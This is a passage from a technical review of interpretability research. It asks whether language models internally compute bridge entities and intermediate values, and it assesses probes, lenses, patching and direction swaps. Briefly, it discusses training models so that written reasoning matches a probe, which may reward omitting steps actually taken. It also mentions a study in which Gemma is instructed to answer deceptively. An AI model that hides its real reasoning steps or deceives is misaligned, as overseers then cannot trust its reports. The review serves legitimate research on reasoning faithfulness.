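That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Many of these cases ended in a wrong answer, so there is no correct answer for a shortcut to explain. Gemma answered only 32.9% of the questions correctly, so even if all of those were among the 54.3%, the other 21.4 points would be wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, at least 36–39% of the cases in this column ended in a wrong answer, depending on the model. The column also includes cases where the reasoning names the wrong bridge entity and the probe doesn't find that one either. In some of these, the model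 probably lacked the relevant fact and guessed.

A more basic problem is that if the model writes "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber", its final hidden state at "is" must have given "Justin" a good probability. The bridge entity was therefore linearly readable there, through the model's own output matrix, one token after the place where the probe found nothing. These cases are close to the positive controls that a miss rate requires, and if we treat them as such, the probe missed most of them. Hong and colleagues could reply that a model may write the bridge entity and then ignore it when giving the final answer, which is quite possible, but a probe at the subject's name cannot test it.

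The choice of positions probably accounts for some of the misses. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the reasoning begins "The game 'Plane Crazy' is developed by". At the end of the title, the model hasn't yet reached "developed", so it is less likely to have retrieved the developer. This doesn't explain misses in the question itself, which mentions the developer before the title.

The probe may miss at either position because it was trained on one kind of question and tested on another. It learned a direction for "Justin" from prompts that ask for a spouse. When the prompt asks for the spouse's mother, the same token may carry information about both relations, and that direction may work less well. Labelling by first token also gives people who share a first name the same label, so the probe can't tell them apart. And if no answer in the training questions starts with a certain token,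 the probe has no examples of it to learn from.

Hong and colleagues report probe accuracy of 83–91% on held-out data across their three tasks (the other two concern misleading hints and multiplication), but they do not state whether the figure for the two-hop task comes from single-hop or two-hop questions. If it comes from single-hop questions, it shows that the probe learned its training task but not whether it transfers to two-hop questions. Comparing the readability of over 80% at one hop with 11–30% at two would also be unfair, because the labels are the correct answers whether or not the model knows them, and these models got most of the two-hop questions wrong. A fair comparison would include only questions where the model can do the first hop when asked for it alone.

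The second check compares the probe with a tuned lens, applied at every layer but only at the same two positions. The two agreed on 86–92% of questions. However, the probe found the bridge entity in only 11–21% of the cases in this comparison, so a lens that never found it would have agreed with the probe on 79–89%. Most of the agreement comes from cases where neither readout found the bridge entity.

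These doubts matter in practice because Hong and colleagues also train the models to make their written reasoning agree with the probe. In Qwen3, the largest change was that the model stopped naming bridge entities that the probe couldn't find. They describe this as more honest reporting. But if many of the probe's negatives are false negatives, the training partly rewards a model for leaving out steps it took.

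### Sums that need one, two or three steps

Arithmetic avoids several of these difficulties. Each intermediate value is a single digit, researchers can generate as many training examples as they like, and the model needs no facts beyond addition and subtraction. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Given three solved examples, the model reasons in a fixed format. It copies the equations, writes "B = 5", substitutes the 5 into the first equation and ends with "A = 6".

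They trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, which covers positions far more thoroughly than two-token tests do. Each probe had 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. No sum such as 2 + 3 appeared in both sets, so a probe could not easily succeed by memorising sums. The table shows the best accuracy any probe reached in Qwen2.5 7B *before* the written reasoning began.

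| Problem | Value | Operations needed | Best probe accuracy before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A | A | 1 | 49.2% |
| | B | 2 | 21.6% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% |

Here readability clearly falls as steps are added. A value stated in the problem is perfectly readable, a value that takes one operation is readable about a third to half of the time, and anything further is hardly readable. Because the ten digits aren't equally common, a probe can score above 10% by always choosing the most common one. For A in the third problem, the best probe accuracy is exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested, which is probably the score from that strategy. So for values that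 need two or three operations, probe accuracy is at or near the level of guessing.

During the written reasoning, all of these values become at least 94.7% readable, typically a few tokens before the model writes them. The other models behave similarly. On the third problem, B is 29–67% readable before the reasoning, and A is 18–26% readable.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that models work out the answer while writing, not when they first read the problem. They count a value as computed only once a probe's accuracy passes 90%, so 50% counts as a failure. But 50% is far above chance, and it suggests that the model often does the easy sum on first reading, or does part of it. The two versions of the paper show how much the conclusion depends on the threshold. The first, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), still states in its related-work section that models solve simple subproblems on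 the first pass, but reports in its results section that they solve them all later.

A problem with an irrelevant equation supports the idea of partial computation. The prompt includes "C = 4 + 5", which has no bearing on A. Before the reasoning starts, C is almost as readable in Qwen2.5 7B as B, which the model does need (43.7% against 47.7%). In the 32-billion-parameter version, C is slightly more readable than B. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids computing values it doesn't need, because C never becomes more than 44% readable in the 7B version. But the models seem to start on any sum whose numbers are available, and only later drop the ones that don't matter.

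To see what the answer depends on, Kudo and colleagues patched in hidden states from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing states in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing states in the question had little effect. Qwen2.5 7B's output "B = 5" depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in the reasoning and hardly at all on the original in the question, where B was already partly readable. In some other model families, the original had a weak influence. This is good evidence that models given written steps rely on the most recent ones. It is much weaker evidence about two-hop questions without written reasoning, because the test supplied the text of the earlier steps for the model to read.

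In an appendix experiment closer to those questions, Kudo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B to give A immediately, without writing out any steps, and it was right 77.8% of the time. Before the answer began, B was 69.1% readable and A 40.8%, compared with 50.5% and 17.9% when the model was going to write out its reasoning first. Once the answer had begun, B reached 79.2% and A 80.7%. So the poor readability of two-step values in the table is partly an effect of the format. A model that is about to copy out the whole problem doesn't need to solve it in advance, so it does less of the work early than a model that must answer at once.

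This is also some of the best evidence from trained linear probes that an unwritten intermediate value can be readable. Kudo and colleagues treat it as a negative result because no probe passed 90%, and they infer that the values are probably missing when the model fails. On average, the value of B was readable about as often as the answer was right, which fits that interpretation. To confirm it, they would need to check whether the probe and the model fail on the same problems.

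An earlier experiment found much less. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) asked the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to find A in problems such as "E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1" without writing any steps. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt recovered the starting value and the final answer in the later layers, but hardly recovered the values in between, particularly in longer problems. The model still answered 83.2% of four-step problems and 65.2% of five-step problems correctly. Yu speculates that the model guesses from experience instead of calculating.

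The first of the five steps only states the value of E, which leaves four sums to do. Even so, with 20 possible answers, the model is unlikely to have reached 65% accuracy by guessing. The missing values may have been at earlier positions in the prompt. Because the lines give the values in order, the model could work out D at the end of the second line and C at the end of the third, leaving only the last step for the end of the prompt. Yu's own results give this some support. When he reversed the lines, so that each variable came before the information needed to compute it, accuracy on five-step problems fell from 65.2% to 14.9%. A model that worked line by line would do much worse after this change, though the unfamiliar layout might also lower accuracy. The probes also had little training data, with 1,600 examples for hidden states of 8,192 coordinates.

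Yu's method can detect intermediate values at the last token, since it found them in a Mistral 7B model that other researchers had trained to work without written steps by gradually removing them. The values appeared one after another, each in later layers than the one before. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before reaching the last two steps. Yet this model was less accurate than Qwen on three-step problems, at 78.2% compared with 99.8%, and its accuracy on five-step problems was 4.8%. Whether a probe can read the steps in order therefore does not indicate which model combines them more accurately.

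### Three and four hops, and answers that appear before their bridges

For factual chains longer than two hops, the main evidence comes from Patchscopes. If a model takes hops in order, the first bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer, and extra hops should push the answer to later layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) on questions of two to four hops from *MQuAKE*. They used the same procedure as Biran and colleagues and looked for every entity in the chain at the last token of the subject's name and the last token of the question. The table covers questions where the model correctly answered the whole question and each hop on its own.

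| Model | Hops | Questions | First layer with first bridge, at subject | First layer with final answer, at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and argue that it rules out a strict hop-by-hop process, in which the bridge entities would have to appear before the answer.

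Their alternative has two stages. In the early layers, the model recalls a broad range of facts connected with the question. Some of this recall runs "vertically", as successive layers at the subject's name bring up the first bridge entity, then the next. Some runs "horizontally", as later tokens take in more of the question and call up facts from further along the chain without waiting for the bridges. In the deeper layers, attention then picks out whatever is relevant to the answer. Liu and colleagues express this as a sum over routes to the answer. Leaving out the minor routes, it comes to

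P(answer) ≈ P(hop route) · P(hop 1) · … · P(hop k) + P(direct route) · P(answer by direct route)

The formula helps explain why inversion might increase with the number of hops. If each hop succeeds 80% of the time, the product is 0.64 for two hops but 0.41 for four, while the direct term need not shrink. As questions get longer, a larger share of the model's correct answers would therefore come from the direct route, which is close to what other researchers call a shortcut. On this account, the first and second views of multi-hop reasoning are each right about some questions, and the proportion each is right about changes as chains get longer.

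The evidence for the inversion is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The inversion occurs in only one of the table's six rows. GPT-J shows nothing similar with four hops, although 42 questions are too few to settle much. For Llama 3, the two averages may cover different questions, since each entity has a first layer only where Patchscopes found it. Patchscopes found both the first bridge and the answer in 116 of the four-hop questions. The answer came first in 69.8% of those (95% confidence interval 61–77%), compared with 46.0% for three hops and 37.2% for two. The rise looks real, but 37% is surprisingly high for two-hop questions, where the averages show the normal order by a wide margin. The method may often get the order wrong.

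This suspicion is well founded because the measure is the *first* layer at which an entity appears, so a single accidental hit can determine it. Patchscopes produces fairly random text when the inserted state comes from an early layer, and Liu and colleagues note that this text often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. In a 32-layer model, inserting each state at every layer and sampling three times at each gives 96 chances for a hit. If a country came up by accident in 0.5% of continuations (a figure invented for illustration), it would appear at least once in 38% of cases, regardless of the question. An answer from a small group, such as the continents, is much easier to hit by accident than the name of a particular author.

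Liu and colleagues tried to remove such accidents by discarding the 90% of continuations that had least in common with the question. The inversion shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.78 when they filtered within each question, and to 0.17 when they filtered across the whole dataset. At the subject's name, the first bridge entity moved only from layer 5.61 to about 5.9, but the final answer moved from 4.64 to 6.98 or 10.26, depending on the filter. This suggests that many of the early appearances of final answers were noise. A more convincing control would count how often Patchscopes produces the answer to a different four-hop question from the same hidden states.

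Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early states affect the output, by replacing single activations with ones from a run in which they had added random noise to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers at the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject did, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, disturbing the end of the question had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject. These results fit poorly with their account, because Llama 3 is the model in which the answer appears early, yet its early states at the end of the question seem to contribute little to the output. GPT-J does seem to depend on its early states there, but its four-hop answers don't appear before the first bridge.

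Liu and colleagues' figures don't show a steady loss of readability with more hops, either. If the usable questions came from the correctly answered ones, Patchscopes found both the first bridge and the answer in 42% of two-hop questions, 56% of three-hop questions and 42% of four-hop questions. Kudo and colleagues' linear probes, by contrast, dropped almost to chance accuracy after one operation. The tasks differ too much to attribute this gap to the readout method. But one would expect Patchscopes to work better on long chains and to provide weaker evidence of what is linearly readable, because the layers of the second run can complete a hop themselves.

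### Steps spread over several positions

Models normally have to produce the answer straight after the question, which leaves few token positions for computing it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (July 2026) added positions by putting meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 upwards, between the question and the answer. They used DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion), which are far larger than the other models in this section.

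The filler made the models more accurate. DeepSeek's score on chains of equations rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi's from 18.4% to 36.4%. On questions whose answer is a letter, such as the last letter of the name of Haryana's capital, DeepSeek went from 61% to 70%. The improvement was smaller on sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, where DeepSeek went from 21.1% to 24.1% and Kimi from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the models use the extra positions to work on a question they have already read.

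Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, looking only at number tokens. In DeepSeek, with ten dots between a two-fact question and its answer, the first number was most readable in the first few dots and the second number in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. A J-lens showed all three peaks at the same layers and positions, with accuracy within two percentage points of the logit lens. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was not.

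Without the dots, the sum was readable at the answer position, but the two numbers were faint and not clearly separated. A researcher who looked only there might have concluded that the model had never retrieved them. The dots may have changed what the model did as well as where, so this doesn't prove that the numbers were present all along. But the equation problems suggest that the underlying process is similar with and without dots. Without them, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 dots, the values kept the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value became readable just before the model wrote it, as in Kudo and colleagues' sums.

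To test whether the models use this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the attention layers' stored keys and values at the filler positions, which later tokens can read, from one run into another. The two runs' questions shared one number but not the other. For example, both might ask for a person's age at death plus 93, but about different people. After the copying, the answer to the first run's question rose from a typical rank of about 96th to about 11th among possible next tokens, and it ranked first 13% of the time. On the equation problems, it rose from about 236th to 15th and ranked first 6.4% of the time. The filler therefore carries information that affects the answer, but the model usually has other sources too, including the question itself. For sums of two facts, copying only the positions where a number was readable had most of the effect of copying them all.

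Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing what to look for, as anyone monitoring a model would have to. They collected the logit-lens scores from all the filler positions, subtracted the average over many examples to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question, and ranked the tokens by the remaining scores. The right value was among the top two tokens in 35–85% of examples, depending on the model and task. When they gave the top 50 tokens to another language model to interpret, it picked out the right values in 82–94% of examples. Controls in which they removed the true values from the list suggest that it could not have done this by solving the problem itself.

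This is a much better result than Hong and colleagues' 11–30%, and the readout needed no training. The results differ partly because Brauer and colleagues combined many positions, while Hong and colleagues used two. The targets also matter because numbers, chemical elements and cities mostly have short names with a distinctive first token, whereas TwoHopFact includes many people. Nobody has yet added a row of dots after the question about *Cape Fear* and checked whether Martin Scorsese appears in the readout.

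## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

If Martin Scorsese's name did appear among the dots, we would know that the model had represented him, but not that its answer, 1942, depended on that representation. To find out, we would have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

A network with three units shows why even a perfect probe can't settle the matter. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set its weights by hand so that it adds three whole numbers, i, j and k. The units and the output are

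u₁ = i + j

u₂ = i + j + k

u₃ = k

output = 0 · u₁ + 1 · u₂ + 0 · u₃

For 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The output ignores the first and third units, so if we changed the 5 to 500, the network would still answer 9. But a probe would seem to confirm a researcher's suspicion that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, because it can read 5 from the first unit and 4 from the third, and would be right for every input.

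Patching exposes the mistake. In a run on 6, 1 and 4, the first unit holds 7. Copying that 7 into the run on 2, 3 and 4 would make a two-step network output 7 + 4 = 11, but this network still outputs 9. Geiger and colleagues accept the two-step account of a network only if the network's output matches the account's prediction after every such patch.

Those weights were chosen rather than learned, but training could also produce a value that the answer doesn't depend on. A language model's hidden state at one token helps to predict many later tokens, so the model might identify the spider because the next sentence could well mention it, whether or not it uses that information to work out the number of legs.

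### A direct path beside the bridge

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a two-step path in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They broke the model's activity into features, which are directions that each tend to represent one recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another. Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, alongside the path through Texas.

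A model can use both the bridge entity and a shortcut to reach the same answer, which makes replacement experiments harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that the path through the state adds 3 points to the score of that state's capital, while the direct path adds 2 points to Austin. Austin normally gets 5 points. When Texas is replaced with California, Sacramento gets 3 points and Austin keeps 2, so the answer changes even though 40% of Austin's original score came from the shortcut. If the two figures were swapped, Austin would still score higher, 3 to 2, and the replacement would appear to have failed even though the model was using Texas. A successful replacement therefore shows that the bridge entity can outweigh any shortcut, but it does not rule one out.

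### Swapping one animal for another

The spider experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) is a narrower kind of replacement. At each layer, the J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, which is one row of the matrix UJₗ. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix V = [v_spider v_ant] and compute

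c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by V⁺ gives the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to h, and σ swaps those amounts.

The pseudoinverse matters because the two directions may overlap. For example, if v_spider is (1, 0, 0) and v_ant is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the hidden state h = (5.6, 0.8, 3) contains 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 3). Projecting h onto v_ant would give 4 units of "ant" instead of 1, because v_spider points partly in the same direction. The pseudoinverse recovers the correct amounts, 5 and 1. Swapping them gives h′ = (4, 4, 3) and leaves the remainder unchanged.

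The researchers made this change at every token position. After changing the answer to the spider prompt from 8 to 6, they tried 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the bridge entity in each with a random alternative from the same category. A swap succeeded only if the answer that fits the new entity ranked first. The success rate was 54% for Haiku 4.5, 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Opus 4.5. If each prompt contributed one trial, the 95% confidence interval for 70% is about 56–81%, so Haiku's lower score could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the successes themselves, because an arbitrary disturbance would very rarely produce the specific answer that fits the new entity, such as 6 legs for an ant.

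But the direction for "ant" might already contain some "6". In that case, the swap would insert the new answer directly, and the model would not need to work out how many legs an ant has. To test this, the researchers compared swapping bridge entities with swapping answers at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If bridge swaps worked only by inserting an answer, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. The bridge swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which is fairly strong evidence for a second step between the animal and the number. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had removed any trace of "6" from the "ant" direction and shown that the swap still worked.

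Another example bears on whether the readable English antonym in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks was only a competing answer. When Sonnet 4.5 has to give the antonym of the Chinese word for "small", the J-lens shows "big" in English before the model answers in Chinese. Swapping the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changes the output to the Chinese word for "long". If the English word were only a competing answer, replacing it should not determine which Chinese word the model outputs.

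In all three Claude models, swaps along J-lens directions changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. On the multi-hop prompts, removing the J-lens direction for the bridge entity also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Yet the logit lens was only slightly worse than the J-lens at finding the bridge entity on these prompts. So two lenses can be almost equally good at detecting "spider" but differ a lot in how well they locate the part of the hidden state that the answer depends on.

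### What a failed swap may mean

Three in ten swaps failed in the two larger models. A failure could be due to a shortcut from webs to eight legs, a swap that was too weak, or a swap that altered the wrong direction. A larger experiment in the same study helps separate these possibilities. It used prompts that name an entity outright, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The researchers made the same swap in each prompt, for example from France to China, and checked whether the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

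Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, so some of the failures occurred because the swap was too weak. In most failed cases the model still gave the original answer, though the new answer had often moved up the ranking. Results varied greatly between categories. Country swaps succeeded 42 times out of 48, month swaps succeeded less often, and animal swaps rarely did. Number-word swaps never succeeded at the ordinary strength.

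The swap failed mostly where the hidden state had pointed only weakly towards the original entity's J-lens direction. The researchers give two possible reasons for the failures on number words. The model may handle small numbers without using the J-lens directions, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't line up with the directions for single number tokens. In the second case, the swap would fail even if the model did use the number as an intermediate step. Swaps do sometimes work on numbers. In the line-length experiment, a swap changed the model's stated count from 46 to 65, although it didn't change the line breaks.

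Names that take several tokens are a particular problem. On prompts with bridge entities of one to four tokens, both reading and swapping with the J-lens became much less successful as the names got longer. The researchers therefore built a "template lens" with a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, including long ones. For a word w, they collect passages that stop just before w would naturally appear and average the hidden states at the last token. They then compute

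t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for w, μ is the average over all the words, and Σ is a table of how the coordinates of the hidden states vary together. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to variation that all the passages share, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

On these prompts the template lens worked about equally well for bridge entities of every length. When the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed its answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the first tokens of the two names did not. Some J-lens swaps therefore fail because the tokeniser splits names into pieces, and these failures are little evidence of how the model reasons.

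The template lens would suit the *Cape Fear* question, since a researcher could build a template for "Scorsese" and swap it for another director's. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early in place of the intermediate one, so the researcher would have to check that a director's template didn't already contain his year of birth.

After a successful swap, the later layers can evidently turn the ant direction into a 6, but this doesn't establish how much they rely on the spider direction in an ordinary run. The swap may put the model into a state that no prompt has ever produced, with the ant direction active in a sentence about webs. Removing the spider direction without adding another is a better test of reliance, because the model then has to compute its answer from whatever remains.

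### Readable in every task, used in only some

The J-lens study contains a clear natural counterpart to the three-unit network. The researchers gave Claude passages whose language was obvious but never named, and set it four kinds of task on each: naming the language, answering a question that depends on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four.

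The researchers then swapped Spanish for French throughout the question. When asked for an author, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. But it continued the Spanish passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the author and currency answers almost always changed to match the swap, while the continuation and detection tasks were largely unaffected.

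A probe for "Spanish" would have scored about equally well on all four tasks, so it could not have revealed the difference. To continue the passage, the model still needed information about which language to write in, so it must have used another representation of the same fact. Even when a swap shows that the answer does not depend on one particular trace, the model may still depend on the information.

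The model can also use the same trace differently at different depths. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. On 63 items of this kind, removing the implied concept's direction in the early part of the J-lens's working range hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but the model made about five times as many mistakes when it had to avoid naming it. Removing the direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either case.

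This matters for two-hop questions because researchers often intervene at a single layer. If they had removed the trace of France only from the early layers and asked the model only to name the country, they might have concluded that the model did not use the early trace.

### Which part of a probe direction matters

The swaps so far used directions taken from a lens. A probe's direction comes instead from examples of the bridge entity, with no reference to the model's output. To find out how much of such a direction the model uses, the researchers built a simple probe for each bridge entity. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply the entity in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the entities.

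They then split each probe direction into two parts. The first is the closest approximation they could build by adding up 25 J-lens directions with positive weights, and the second is the remainder. They call the set of all vectors that a small number of J-lens directions can form in this way the J-space. The J-space part usually accounts for only 10–15% of the probe direction's variance.

The researchers swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts, for example exchanging China for France.

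| What they swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new entity |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two entities | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The small part of the probe is about as effective as the J-lens directions, while the large part is less than half as effective. In the last row, the researchers kept the J-space amounts for the original entity at their values from the ordinary run. They infer that the large part works mostly indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new entity into the J-space. I think this is the most likely explanation, but holding those amounts fixed also restores "China" at every layer, which could account for some of the drop from 28% to 6%.

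The definition of the J-space part favours it to some extent, because the J-lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's output, but this probably doesn't account for the whole difference. It would explain why the "France" direction makes the model more likely to output "France", but not why the direction makes the model output France's capital when the question asks for a capital.

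A linear probe's accuracy and the model's use of the probe's direction can depend on different parts of that direction. A probe trained to recognise China will use anything in the hidden state that separates China from other countries, and most of that may have little effect on the model's answer. Researchers who remove or swap the whole direction can't tell which part changed the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) divides a probe for truth more finely. In the study, Gemma 2 9B judges whether factual statements are true or false, rather than answering multi-hop questions, and is instructed to answer deceptively. The probe distinguishes true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98.

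They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of features, only some of which are active at a time. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is, then the probe's score is roughly

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, well above the two or three expected by chance. Still, most of the features closest to the probe were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

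Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal-sized set of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score far more than removing the shared ones, so a researcher looking only at that score would have thought the probe-only features mattered more.

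Part of the reason is that the first ranking ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 2 adds 0.6. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the score, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers. So a probe can help researchers find features that the model uses, provided they consider how much each feature contributes to the score and not only the probe's weights. Inactivity doesn't explain the whole difference, however, because the 16 features best aligned with the probe made up more of the hidden state than the shared ones did, yet removing them changed fewer answers.

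Removing the entire probe direction changed only 18% of the answers, even though the probe was nearly perfect. The other 82% might have stayed the same because the model had copies of the information elsewhere, or because it favored those answers too strongly for the removal to reverse them. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". This looks more like a general push towards "False" than a change in which statements the model treats as true. The study used one model, one layer and a yes-or-no task, so the percentages don't carry over to bridge entities. But it does show that removing a direction can leave most answers unchanged even when that direction predicts a fact almost perfectly.

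### Three numbers in order, and what happens without them

When a problem has several intermediate values, researchers can also check whether they appear in the order of the calculation. The J-lens study gives Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model answers correctly and immediately with 49. The intermediate values are 4 + 17 = 21 and 21 × 2 = 42.

Layer depths here run from 0 for the first layer to 100 for the last. In roughly the first third of the model, none of the three numbers (21, 42 and 49) is visible in the J-lens. All three then rise together until about layer 71, where they separate and 21 reaches the top of the list. The number 42 reaches the top about eight points later, and 49 does so only in the final layers. The researchers report that, in patching experiments, the answer depended on these values at the same depths.

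The first stage, in which all three numbers rise together, doesn't fit a strict sequence. The model may be giving some weight to several plausible numbers before it settles on each one, much as Shalev and colleagues suggest for colours and countries. The later order is what we would expect from step-by-step calculation. The demonstration also shows that an unwritten value two operations deep can be readable, whereas Kudo and colleagues' probes hardly detected such values in a much smaller model that was about to write out its working. But it is a single demonstration with short numbers, so it doesn't show how often the order holds across problems.

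Ablation tests whether the model can still answer without such traces. At each token position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any tokens among the ten most likely outputs in the ordinary run, to avoid simply deleting the answer. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts fell significantly, and it dropped to almost zero when they ablated the widest range of layers. The same ablation changed far fewer predictions on ordinary text.

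This is strong evidence that the model needs something in the J-space to answer two-hop questions, but not that it needs the bridge entity in particular. The ten directions could also include the relation, the type of answer required or the general topic. The ablation also impaired other tasks. With the J-space ablated, Sonnet 4.5 scored below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage. So the ablation may hurt performance on two-hop questions because it impairs open-ended recall and writing in general.

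On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, ablation hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Both cases require the same facts and arithmetic, so a general loss of knowledge can't easily explain the difference. The researchers suggest that writing out steps replaces some of the computation the model would otherwise do in the J-space. This fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that models that write out their reasoning depend mostly on the steps they have just written.

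### Attention heads that may carry the bridge entity

Nobody outside Anthropic can change Claude's hidden states, so independent tests have to use open models. Brauer and colleagues intervened in open models by copying stored attention values rather than swapping J-lens directions. The most recent work on open models, from October 2026, examines the parts that move information through the network.

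Each attention layer has many heads, and each head draws information from earlier token positions in its own way. If a model identifies Japan while reading a person's name and gives Japan's currency at the end of the question, some heads should carry Japan, or something derived from it, from the name to the end. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) searched for such heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept only questions where the model could answer both single hops but could not guess the answer from a shortened version of the question.

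For each head, they estimated how much the model's success depended on it in three situations. The model had to find the bridge entity (I₁), answer the whole two-hop question (I₁₂), or answer the second hop with the bridge entity supplied (I₂). The score is

score = z(I₁) + z(I₁₂) − z(I₂)

where z puts the three measures on the same scale. A head that matters only for recalling currencies should lose points through the last term, because it is just as important when the prompt mentions Japan. Kim and colleagues took the heads that scored highly in all five languages. They then replaced each head's output with its average and kept the head only if this made the right answer less likely. Of the 5,120 heads in each model, 70 survived in Llama and 42 in Qwen.

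Replacing all of these heads together raised the negative log-likelihood of the right answer by 0.84 to 2.07 in the four languages other than English, which was 39 to 89 times the rise from replacing random heads in the same layers. A rise of 2.07 cuts the probability of the right answer to about an eighth of what it had been. Replacing random heads never lowered that probability by more than about 5%.

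Kim and colleagues also doubled the output of the general heads on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in one of the other languages. Llama then got 36.9–51.7% of these questions right, depending on the language, and Qwen got 12.0–34.8%. When random heads were doubled instead, Llama got an average of 10.2% right and Qwen 5.4%. The researchers describe the failures as cases where the model gives the general heads too little weight. But the output of these heads was almost the same size when the model failed as when it succeeded, and the researchers accept that the problem could be *what* the heads carry rather than how strongly they carry it.

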